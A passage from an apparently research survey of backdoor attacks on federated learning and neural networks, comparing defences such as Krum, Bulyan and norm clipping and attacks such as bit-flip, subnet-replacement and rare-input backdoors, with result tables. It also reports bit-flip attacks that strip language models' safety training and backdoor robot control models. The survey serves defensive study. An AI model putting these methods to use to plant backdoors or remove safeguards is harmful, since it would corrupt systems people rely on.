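1. The server runs Krum, moves the winner to a list of selected updates, and repeats this until the list holds $n-2f$ updates.
2. For each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

The second step removes the 3,300σ shift because most of the selected updates come from honest participants, whose values for that weight are close together. An attacker can then move each weight only about as far as honest participants' values for it differ.

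Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ participants to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so it can handle just under a quarter being malicious, while Krum can handle almost half. Bulyan also discards much of what honest participants send. With 51 participants and $f=12$, it selects 27 updates and then averages only three values for each weight. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) introduces a successor, multi-Bulyan, which learns about as fast as plain averaging when nearly all participants are honest.

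Comparing every pair of updates also takes a lot of computation. A round of 6,500 phones, like those in the Gboard run, has 21 million pairs, and the server would have to compare each pair on every weight.

### Small shifts on every weight

Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean still let an attacker make a small change to every weight. Suppose 12 of 51 participants report a value for one weight that is above everyone else's. The median is then the 26th-lowest of the 39 honest values instead of the 20th, which is about 0.4 standard deviations too high. Noise in the honest updates changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels, but an attacker can shift each weight in the same direction every round.

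*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that hides a backdoor within the normal spread of participants' values. The malicious participants first train honestly and use their own results to estimate the mean and spread of everyone's values, which works because the data are evenly mixed across participants. They then train a backdoored model while keeping every weight within a narrow band around the estimated mean. Some honest values lie further from the mean than the malicious ones, so a server that removes the extremes removes honest values first.

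In the main backdoor test, 12 of 51 participants were malicious, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. The test used a network with about 80,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits and one with about a million weights that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 network was 59.6% accurate when nobody attacked it.

| Server's rule | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs | Main-task accuracy, photographs |
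|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the malicious updates with 39 honest ones. Krum doesn't dilute updates, so when it picks a malicious one, the shared model receives the whole change. Bulyan's first step can raise the malicious share from 24% to 44%, since all 12 malicious updates may be among the 27 it selects.

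Plain averaging is still vulnerable to backdoors. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger shifts in another digit experiment, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images under plain averaging, and main-task accuracy was 95.6%. An attacker can also use model replacement against it.

The "little" in the title refers to the size of the changes, not the number of attackers, who made up nearly a quarter of the participants and took part in every round. That would be very hard to arrange among millions of phones. On the photographs, main-task accuracy fell by four to eight percentage points under the three defences, a drop the server might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect. The test also doesn't show how long the backdoor would last after the attackers left.

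### When honest participants disagree

The discussion so far assumes that honest updates differ only by noise around a common mean. When data is distributed unevenly across participants, their updates can have different means, and a rule that selects a typical update may ignore many honest participants. If 51 participants submit a change of +1 to a weight and 50 submit −1, the average is close to zero, but Krum and the median both return +1.

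Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that outlier-resistant averaging can hurt a model when nobody attacks it. They trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest participants on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while two outlier-resistant rules, Krum and the median, reached 89.9% and 80.4%. The models trained with those two rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

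In another test, 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant's update. The server can't identify the copies as malicious from their content, because the original is honest. Accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum, compared with 92.7% under averaging.

One fix, bucketing, sorts updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the outlier-resistant rule to the group averages. These averages resemble each other more than the original updates do. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole group's average, so with groups of two, the share of contaminated averages can be double the share of malicious updates. Under the copying attack, groups of two raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum and from 64.3% to 78.6% with the median.

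No aggregation rule can remove the problem entirely. Suppose nine participants want no change to a weight and a tenth wants a change of 10. The right result is the average, 1, if the tenth is honest and has unusual data, but 0 if the tenth is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any value it picks is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\delta$ (delta) be the malicious share and $\zeta^2$ (zeta squared) the variance between honest participants' true gradients. For any training algorithm, there are cases where the squared length of the remaining gradient is at least of the order

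$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Training for longer doesn't help, because the missing information is about who is honest.

Models large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once are an exception. As training goes on, honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so the differences between them disappear and an attempt to derail training becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum if the attackers' share is small enough. Their theorem is about overall accuracy, though, and they describe backdoors as an open problem. A model this large may also have room for a backdoor on inputs that no honest participant has.

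Better estimators can at least reduce the dependence on model size. In the lower bound that Yin and colleagues proved for estimating an average, the number of weights affects only the error from limited data, not the error caused by attackers. Spectral methods are designed to approach this bound. They search for a direction in which the updates vary unusually strongly, as happens when several attackers push the same way, and remove or down-weight the updates responsible.

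According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the spectral methods then available for uneven data took computing time at least on the order of $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For 11 million weights, $d^2$ is 121 trillion. The DnC method saves time by examining a random sample of the weights. In the FedPerturb experiments it sampled 1,000, which would include about five altered weights at most. Accuracy on ResNet18 fell from 88% to 10%, no better than guessing.

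Even without sampling, these methods can miss attackers when there are far fewer participants than weights. With 51 participants and 11 million weights, each honest participant's noise points in a different direction and has a length of about 3,300σ. A method that uses only lengths and angles therefore can't distinguish an honest participant from a lone attacker who shifts one weight by 3,300σ. It can detect two attackers who make the same shift, because the noise of two honest participants almost never points in the same direction.

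## 2019–2025: how few weights a backdoor needs

Distance tests restrict an attacker least when it changes a few weights by a lot, which only helps if changing a few weights is enough to create a backdoor. The best evidence on this comes from experiments outside federated learning, in which the attacker directly edits a finished model. Nothing dilutes the change, and usually nobody trains the model afterwards. Under these conditions, the change needed for a backdoor shrank from a few dozen weights in 2019 to one bit of one weight in 2025. However, the attacks that change the least also restrict which trigger the attacker can use.

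### Four ways of editing a finished model

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, typically 32, or 8 in a model compressed to save memory. Changing one bit can alter a weight slightly or enormously, depending on the bit's position. Some papers count bits instead of weights because their attacker tampers with a computer's memory while the model is in use.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, edited only the last layer of an image classifier, where each weight connects one neuron to the score of one class. They found the neurons with the most influence on the target class and designed a trigger, a small patch on the image, that makes these neurons produce large outputs. They then adjusted the weights between those neurons and the target class. In a ResNet-18 with 88 million bits of weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, changing 84 bits in 24 weights sent 92% of triggered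 images to the target class, but main-task accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%, which a routine test would reveal. Changing 97 weights kept accuracy at 89.1%, and changing more weights hardly improved it.

The results also depended on the task and the target class. With 150 altered weights, the success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 81% to 99% across the ten target classes. On photographs of house numbers, a different network dropped from 99.6% to 73.9% accuracy and assigned only 73.8% of triggered images to the target class.

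*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and Xie, 2021) proposed an attack that requires knowing the model's architecture but not its weights. The attacker trains a separate network that is only one channel wide (a channel is one of the feature detectors in a layer). This narrow network outputs roughly zero for ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, when the trigger is present. The attacker writes it over one channel in each layer of the victim model, cuts its connections to the other channels, and connects its output to the target class. When the trigger appears, this output raises the target class's score, usually by enough to outweigh the rest of the network.

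A fuller paper, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021), tested this on ten separately trained copies of VGG-16, a wide image network. The median success rate was 100%, and the median loss of accuracy was 0.24 percentage points. The narrow path made up less than 0.05% of the network, but this figure leaves out the connections the attacker must cut. In a layer that links 512 channels to 512 others, the path uses one of 262,144 connections, and the attacker must set another 1,022 to zero to isolate it.

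Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for neurons that already responded somewhat differently when the trigger was present, and strengthened the connections between them to form a path to the target class. They wanted to show that an attacker can build a backdoor without training, so they did not try to minimise the number of altered weights, and typically used 3–10% of the neurons in a layer. The attack reached at least 96% success on four image tasks and lowered accuracy by up to about three percentage points.

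Li, Meng and colleagues made the smallest change in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025). They flipped one bit of one last-layer weight, then searched for a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding into it. In their example, the flip raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, so this connection alone adds 15 to the target class's score. Across four image tasks, the average attack success rate was 99.6% and the average drop in accuracy was 0.06 percentage points. The method rejects weights whose changes lower accuracy too much and triggers that fail on sample images, so these averages apply to carefully chosen weights.

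| Attack | Model and data | What changed | Attack success | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights, 2019 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 24 weights (84 bits) | 91.9% | 9.6 |
| Last-layer weights, 2019 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97 weights (413 bits) | 93.2% | 2.8 |
| Subnet replacement, 2021 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | one channel per layer | 100% | 0.24 |
| Handcrafted, 2021 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | selected neurons | 100% | about 0 |
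| One bit, 2025 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 weight (1 bit) | 99.96% | 0.01 |
| One bit, 2025 | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1 weight (1 bit) | 99.3% | 0.003 |

The attacks in the 2025 rows used 32-bit weights, and those in the 2019 rows used 8-bit weights. Flipping one bit can also be enough to backdoor a compressed model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% on compressed models, with no loss of accuracy on average.

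### The trigger does part of the work

Li and colleagues also tested the two halves of their attack separately. On CIFAR-10, the trigger without the flipped bit sent 14.3% of images to the target class, and the flipped bit without the trigger sent 10.2%. A tenth of the images belong to that class anyway, so neither half had much effect alone.

A one-bit backdoor relies on the rest of the network to detect the trigger. The attacker leaves all the earlier layers unchanged and searches for a pattern that already activates them strongly. The attacker therefore can't choose a specific trigger in advance, such as green paint on a car. The 2019 attack has the same restriction, and its results suggest that a bigger trigger can partly make up for a small change to the model. When Rakin and colleagues enlarged the patch from 6% to 12% of the image and altered roughly the same number of weights, success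 rose from 89% to 96% and main-task accuracy from 77% to 91%.

Subnet replacement changes more weights, but the attacker can choose the trigger first because the inserted subnet is what recognises it. Qi and colleagues' backdoor responded to a printed pattern photographed at different distances and angles, and even through a beer glass. "One bit" and "one channel per layer" are therefore not directly comparable, since only subnet replacement lets the attacker choose the trigger first. That makes it closer to what Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted in 2018, when they chose the trigger themselves.

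### Why so few weights can be enough

The usual explanation is that large networks have more weights than they need for their task, so an attacker can overwrite some of them with little loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues found that they could manipulate any one of about 90% of the filters in an image network and lose less than 5% accuracy. When Li and colleagues raised individual last-layer weights to values as high as 30, many of the changes barely affected accuracy.

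Subnet replacement provides a better test, because Qi and colleagues applied the same attack to networks of different widths. If spare capacity matters, losing one channel should hurt a narrow network more, and it did. On CIFAR-10, the median loss was 0.24 points for VGG-16 and 0.64 for another wide network, but 3.45 for the narrower ResNet-110 and 9.37 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. On the larger ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 lost 13.6 points. The networks also differ in ways other than width, so the results don't isolate the effect of width.

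Spare capacity is also unevenly distributed. One copy of ResNet-110 lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, while another fell from 93.3% to 27.9%, so an attacker who overwrites a channel without checking what it does can badly damage the model. Even in the damaged network, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered images. The backdoor's success therefore needs another explanation, since spare capacity only explains why the model still does its ordinary job after the attack.

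Another explanation is that the altered weights form a narrow path from trigger to output that ordinary inputs hardly use. Hong and colleagues tested this fairly directly by making parts of the path inactive on ordinary images. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so it should not change an inactive path. After five further passes of ordinary training, the backdoor's success rate fell by at most about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for backdoors made with poisoned data.

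The path doesn't have to be completely unused. One defence removes filters that are inactive on ordinary images, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor. Hong and colleagues avoided such filters, and their backdoors still worked on at least 81% of triggered images after the removal. In the one-bit illustration, ordinary images also send a weak signal through the altered weight. Raising the weight by 0.75 adds 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to the target class's score for an ordinary image, and 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 for a triggered one. The backdoor seems to depend on the contrast between the two signals.

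The third explanation is the position of the altered weights. A last-layer weight feeds directly into a class's score, with no later layer to weaken or transform the change, so its effect is large and easy to predict. The two attacks that alter the fewest weights both use this layer, but neither altered earlier layers for comparison, so their success doesn't show that late weights are the only suitable ones. Rakin and colleagues also tested a network whose last layer has a different design and is followed by an averaging step. The backdoor reached 99% success, but main-task accuracy fell to 77%, so the design of the network's output end evidently affects how well the change stays hidden.

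### Language models and robots

Most results on language models concern damaging the model or removing its safety training, which aren't backdoors because no trigger activates them. *SBFA* (2025) reduced the accuracy of several language models to almost zero by flipping one bit in each. Such bits were spread across many layers and types of weight, which counts against the idea that only late layers have a large influence. Still, breaking a model is much easier than adding one specific behaviour and leaving everything else intact. According to *TFL* (2026), an attack called PrisonBreak needed fewer than 25 flipped bits to make language models produce harmful content that they would normally refuse.

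*FlipVLA* (2026) puts backdoors into models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions, using only bit flips and no retraining. The trigger is an object in the scene that makes the robot fail at its task. Across two models and four sets of tasks, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, and success on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.5 points. Small edits to the weights can therefore produce backdoors in models that do more than classify images.

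### What changes in federated learning

In some ways a dishonest participant has an easier job than these attackers. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that published bit-flip backdoors are unreliable, because flipping a chosen bit in real memory tends to flip others too, and the reported results often reflect one lucky outcome on one device. A participant can write the numbers it wants into its update. It also receives the current model whenever the server picks it, which helps because Li and colleagues found that an attack planned on an old copy usually fails. After they retrained the CIFAR-10 model for five passes, average success fell to 13%, although the best combination of weight and trigger still reached 99.9%.

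But the participant can't write to the shared model directly, and averaging dilutes the change it sends. If nine other participants leave a weight unchanged, the participant would have to send a change of 7.5 instead of 0.75 to raise that weight from 0.75 to 1.5 in one round.

Dilution matters less if the attacker participates often. Zhuang and colleagues tried subnet replacement in federated learning, with one malicious participant among the ten in each of 200 rounds. If honest training doesn't change the weights in the new path, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the shared model's weights and the attacker's, or 88% of the original gap after 20 rounds. Under plain averaging, the attack worked about as well as on a finished model, but it failed when the server compared updates with each other. The table compares the attack's highest success rate during training with that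 of Zhuang and colleagues' own attack, which alters only backdoor-critical layers. Both rates are for a ResNet18 on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data.

| Server's rule | Subnet replacement | Layer-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 4.4% | 95.9% |
| FLAME | 6.3% | 98.5% |

FLAME is a defence that keeps the largest group of similar updates. Zhuang and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement from about 4% to 96%, but that comparison only holds for a server that filters out distant updates. With uneven data, subnet replacement did slightly better against the two defences, reaching 8.5% and 17.7% at its best, but its average stayed below 5%.

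A distance test caught the attack even though only about 3% of the weights were altered, probably because each of those weights changed so much. If each had changed by the amount typical of an honest update, the altered part would have been only about 17% as long as that update. It becomes as long as the whole honest update when each altered weight changes by about six times the typical amount. Subnet replacement probably exceeds this easily, because it replaces each weight's old value, while a round of honest training changes it only slightly.

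This test doesn't show what would happen to a one-weight backdoor. Such a change might add little to an update's length, but the coordinate-wise median would discard it if it stood out from the honest clients' values.

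## 2019–2026: how small a share of training is enough

Even a backdoor that needs only a few weights has to survive averaging, so its success depends partly on what share of the updates the attacker sends. In 2018 an attacker could insert a backdoor with a single scaled-up update, because the server accepted updates of any length. Since 2019 researchers have disagreed about whether a small minority of attackers is still a threat once the server limits that length. Much of the disagreement arises because they assume different things about how often attackers take part and what data the honest participants have.

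### Limiting the length of every update

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a simple defence called norm clipping. Let $u_i$ be participant $i$'s update, $\|u_i\|$ its length and $M$ the limit. The server then computes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{u_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|u_i\|/M\right)}$$

An update shorter than $M$ enters the average unchanged. If an update has length $10M$, the server divides it by 10, which keeps its direction but shortens it to $M$.

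The researchers also tried adding a little random noise to every weight:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{u_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|u_i\|/M\right)} + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$z$ holds an independent random number for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets their typical size. The same two steps with more noise give differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals little about any one participant. Sun and colleagues call their version "weak" because it adds too little noise for a useful guarantee.

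Suppose the limit on each update's size is 1, the server averages ten updates per round, and the attacker's target model is a distance of 5 from the shared model. A lone attacker can move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round, so it needs at least 50 rounds to reach the target, even if it takes part in every round and the other updates don't counteract its own.

Honest training usually works against the attacker. If honest updates undo 5% of the accumulated shift each round, the shift stops growing at 2, where the 0.1 the attacker adds equals the 0.1 it loses. If the attacker takes part in only one round in ten, the shift never exceeds about 0.25. But if honest training undoes nothing, the same attacker still reaches the target after about 500 rounds.

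More generally, if attackers supply a share $\alpha$ of the updates over $R$ rounds, and the server adds the plain average, their combined push is at most

$$R\,\alpha\,M$$

This limits only their direct push. A small push can also change what honest participants learn later, for better or worse.

Sun and colleagues used about 100 images of handwritten digits from each of 3,383 people. The server picked 30 people per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest participants could hold those same 7s with the correct label. The researchers compared malicious shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, or one malicious update per round and one every ten rounds.

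Without a defence, the attack's success depended mainly on the attacker's share of training, and it was much less effective when that share was below about 1%. The attack was also harder when it targeted more people's handwriting, because the model had to learn more exceptions.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. With 30 updates in the average, a lone attacker could move the model by up to 0.1 per round, as in the toy example. Even though the attacker knew the limit and trained its model to stay within it, the limit largely stopped the backdoor, with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 wasn't enough by itself, but adding noise helped.

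In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective. Their backdoor still worked when the attacker supplied at least 5% of a round's updates, and the settings that stopped it also badly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. They tested next-word prediction with methods designed for privacy, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the digit experiment with a one-pixel trigger and added other tasks. One attacker took part in each of the 300 rounds. The table gives attack success rates.

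| Task | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Mood of tweets | 95% | 43% | 35% |
| Next word on Reddit | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% |

The digit row uses a clipping limit of 5. A limit of 3 reduced attack success to 7%, close to what Sun and colleagues found. The defence was much less effective on Reddit, where the noise also reduced main-task accuracy from about 20% to 17%. Adding enough noise for a real privacy guarantee reduced attack success on digits to 6%, but it also reduced main-task accuracy to 78%, from about 90% with clipping alone.

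Someone also has to check the length of each update. Secure aggregation hides the lengths from the server, and a dishonest participant has no reason to clip its own update. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, which let a participant prove that a hidden number lies within a limit, but efficient versions were still a research problem in 2019.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest participants lack

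In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues questioned the assumption that honest participants can correct the backdoor. The subtitle, "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", is a reply to Sun and colleagues' title. Wang and colleagues' attacker chooses natural inputs so rare that honest participants are unlikely to have any. Formally, each attacked input has probability at most $p$ in the ordinary data, where $p$ is small but not zero.

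In the photograph task, the attacker wanted the model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In the digit task, the attacker wanted it to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. In the sentence task, the attacker wanted it to complete prompts about Athens with unflattering words. None of these examples appeared in the original training data.

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a finished model. Suppose a change of length less than $\varepsilon$ to each of $k$ rare inputs would make the model give the attacker's label. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, changing the weights $W$ of one layer to some $W'$ has the same effect on the unaltered inputs and leaves the labels of ordinary inputs correct, with

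$$\|W-W'\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

$\rho$ (rho) measures how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $k = 100$ and $\rho = 1$, the required change is at most 5, which is also the distance in the toy example.

A companion bound shows that the change can't be small if a backdoored input and an ordinary one produce almost the same response in that layer, which gives attackers another reason to target unusual inputs.

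The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. It covers networks in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer, and the chosen layer's responses to all the inputs must be linearly independent. The layer therefore needs at least as many neurons as there are ordinary and backdoored inputs combined, which is more than 50,000 for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training photographs. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists nearby, not that an attacker can get the shared model there through averaging.

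The experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence of how small a share is enough. In four of the five tasks, one attacker took part every ten rounds and supplied 1% of the updates for photographs and tweets, 0.33% for digits and 0.1% for next-word prediction. In the fifth, a larger image task, one attacker took part every four rounds and supplied 2.5% of the updates. Wang and colleagues report that their backdoors worked in all five tasks when attackers made up 0.5–1% of participants, which is one or two of the 200 participants in the photograph task.

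Norm clipping did not prevent the backdoor, because an attacker can keep its updates within the limit and build the backdoor up over many rounds. When the attacker acted less often, down to once every 100 rounds, the backdoor took longer to appear but still grew stronger. Adding noise weakened the backdoor but also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and reduced it even more on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

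Krum, which keeps only the most typical update, was even worse for honest participants with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never used any of their updates. In another test, one honest participant had 588 pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected that participant's updates along with the attacker's, and the resulting model couldn't recognise WOW planes.

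The attack weakened when honest participants also had the rare inputs. It was still fairly strong when the attacker held half of the examples and about 2% of honest participants held the rest, but weaker when the attacker held only a tenth and about 5% of honest participants held the rest. This limits which inputs the attacker can target. For example, if many people use the model on Southwest planes, some of them probably have pictures of those planes on their phones.

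An artificial trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, may not avoid this problem, even though only the attacker's data contains it. Naseri and colleagues used such a trigger on digits, and clipping still reduced its success to 7%. A digit with one altered pixel looks almost exactly like an ordinary digit, so training on ordinary digits probably works against the backdoor. That would fit Wang and colleagues' companion bound. How different the attacked inputs are from ordinary data seems to matter, as well as how rare they are.

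### How many phones is one per cent?

A share of 0.5–1% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 5 to 10 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who object to assuming such large shares, consider two kinds of attacker realistic. One poisons the data on many devices without seeing the model, and the other fully controls far fewer devices and adapts its updates as training proceeds. They tested shares of 0.1% for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, which would still be about 1 million and 100,000 Gboard phones, respectively.

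Their attacks were untargeted, so the results show lost accuracy, not backdoors. Under plain averaging, poisoned data reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%, and manipulated updates reduced it to 73.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, which seems too favourable when one participant in 10,000 can cause a ten-point loss. But with existing defences, even attackers who control 1% of participants usually reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point.

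They recommend norm clipping because it protected against their attacks about as well as more complicated defences and barely reduced accuracy. In a test with 1,000 participants and no attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.6% with either plain averaging or clipping, compared with 81.1% for Bulyan and 46.9% for Krum.

This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, whose attacker may face almost no opposition on rare inputs. But the argument about scale applies to both kinds of attack, since the limit on the attackers' push, $R\alpha M$, depends on their share of the updates.

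Take the Gboard run of 3,000 rounds and 35.5 million phones again. If the server clips every update to length $M$, adds their plain average and picks malicious phones as often as others, the limits work out as follows:

| Malicious phones | Share of phones | Largest combined push |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.08M |
| 3,550 | 0.01% | 0.3M |
| 35,500 | 0.1% | 3M |
| 355,000 | 1% | 30M |

1,000 hijacked phones could directly move the model by less than a tenth of $M$, the maximum length the server allows for one update. The number of phones per round makes no difference, because picking more phones brings in more malicious updates but dilutes each one. Whether a push of $0.08M$ or $3M$ is enough depends on the backdoor. One that changes only the numbers for a rare word might need a much smaller push than one that changes how the model processes common sentences.

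### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

An attacker who controls several participants can also split the trigger among them, as Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *DBA*. For images, the full trigger is four small bars. Each of four malicious participants trains on images with only one of the bars, and once the model is in use, the attacker puts all four on an image.

This distributed backdoor attack appeared to work much better than giving the whole trigger to one attacker. In one experiment on digits, the four attackers each sent one scaled-up update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the lone attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the attack success rate was 89% for the split trigger and 21% for the whole one. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes backdoors more persistent.

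But the split attack also had four attackers instead of one. The researchers had matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of malicious updates. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of such attacks in November 2026 and found that none had compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers.

The researchers ran this comparison themselves in 875 paired training runs. In the main setting, 100 participants trained an image classifier, and the server picked ten at random each round for 200 rounds. They compared a lone attacker using the whole trigger with groups of four attackers who either all used the whole trigger or used one piece each. On average, the lone attacker sent 20 malicious updates and a group of four sent 80.

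Adding attackers who used the whole trigger raised the success rate in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gains came from tests with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the average gain was at most 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when researchers tuned both versions equally.

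Lian and colleagues also recreated the experiment with scaled-up updates, this time on photographs. After 100 honest rounds, the four attackers with pieces of the trigger kept 8.5 points more success than a lone attacker who had sent one update, reproducing the advantage Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more. A lone attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of them, so the original advantage came mostly from sending four malicious updates instead of one.

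Splitting the trigger can still help, depending on where the pieces are. On CIFAR-10, splitting lowered the attack's success after 100 honest rounds by 9.6 points when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, but raised it by 16.6 points when they were in the four corners of the image. It's unclear whether the distance between the bars or their position in the corners makes the difference.

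The pieces also worked separately. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the whole trigger could miss a piece that still works.

These experiments used small image patches and only five random repetitions per setting, and the corner tests were exploratory. These limitations hardly matter for the effect of adding attackers, which is large and consistent, but they make the results on layout less certain.

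### What random selection does to an attack

In Xie and colleagues' repeated-attack experiments, all the attackers took part in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculated how hard this would be to arrange. If the server picks ten of 100 participants at random, the attacker must control 71 of the 100 for a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are malicious. That figure treats the ten picks as independent. If the server never picks the same participant twice in a round, the attacker needs 69, which is about as unrealistic.

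With ten malicious participants instead, about one round in 120 would include at least four of them. The figure of 71 therefore shows how unrealistic guaranteed participation is, and is not the number of participants an attacker needs for a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also point out that if the server picks a tenth of participants each round, the chance that it picks a particular participant five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The attacker usually doesn't need the same participant each time, though. With ten malicious participants among 100, the chance that each of five given rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

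The threat models in the earlier experiments differ a lot on these points:

| Experiment | Malicious share of updates | How attackers enter rounds | Honest data for the attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, 2019 | 0.33% or 3.3% | Fixed schedule or random selection | Correct labels allowed |
| Rare inputs, 2020 | 0.1–2.5% in the main tests | Fixed schedule | None, or a few participants with correct labels |
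| Split trigger on images, 2020 | 40% in the repeated attack | Guaranteed | No trigger |
| Split-trigger comparison, 2026 | 1% or 4% in the main setting | Random selection | No trigger |

The optimistic result for norm clipping applies when the attacker controls a small share of training and the honest participants have correct labels. The results on rare inputs require an attacker who can participate repeatedly, with few honest participants to undo the backdoor.

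Chen and colleagues then tested six published backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. They gave the attacker control of 1–10% of 100 participants, selected participants at random and didn't let the attacker scale up its updates. Participants had uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. The server used plain averaging with no defence. They measured success over the last tenth of training, because a single round can be misleading.

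In the usual idealised setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the datasets. Under the realistic conditions, the results varied much more:

| Data | Results under realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| Texas100, hospital records | The rare-input attack worked consistently. The distributed attack and model replacement did much worse. |
| Purchase100, shopping records | The distributed attack did well at one attacker share, but main-task accuracy collapsed there. Model replacement mostly failed. |
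| CIFAR-10, photographs | Several attacks still had high success rates, but some varied widely between rounds. |
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | Some otherwise successful attacks varied widely between rounds. |
| IMDB film reviews and AG News articles | Several attacks had high success rates, and the stronger ones did little harm to main-task accuracy. |

More malicious participants didn't always produce a stronger backdoor. Model replacement's poor results are unsurprising, since it depends on multiplying the update. The realistic setting changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from random selection.

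It's also a simulation with 100 participants, and the attacker's smallest share, 1%, is ten times the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested as realistic for phones. One dishonest member out of 100 is more plausible in a group of hospitals.

Of the 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues compared, only three listed a defence against poisoned updates. But twelve supported differential privacy, which usually includes clipping and noise, so more than three may be able to limit malicious updates.

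### Clipping against repeated attacks

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a common test bench for backdoor attacks and defences and used it to compare scaled-up attacks with slower ones. The attacker controlled 10% of participants. In the slower attacks, the server selected participants at random for 300 rounds, and the malicious ones attacked whenever it picked them. In the scaled-up attack, all the malicious participants took part in a single round and multiplied their updates. The table gives average success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

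| Attack | Photographs, averaging | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, averaging | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up, fixed pattern | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeated, fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
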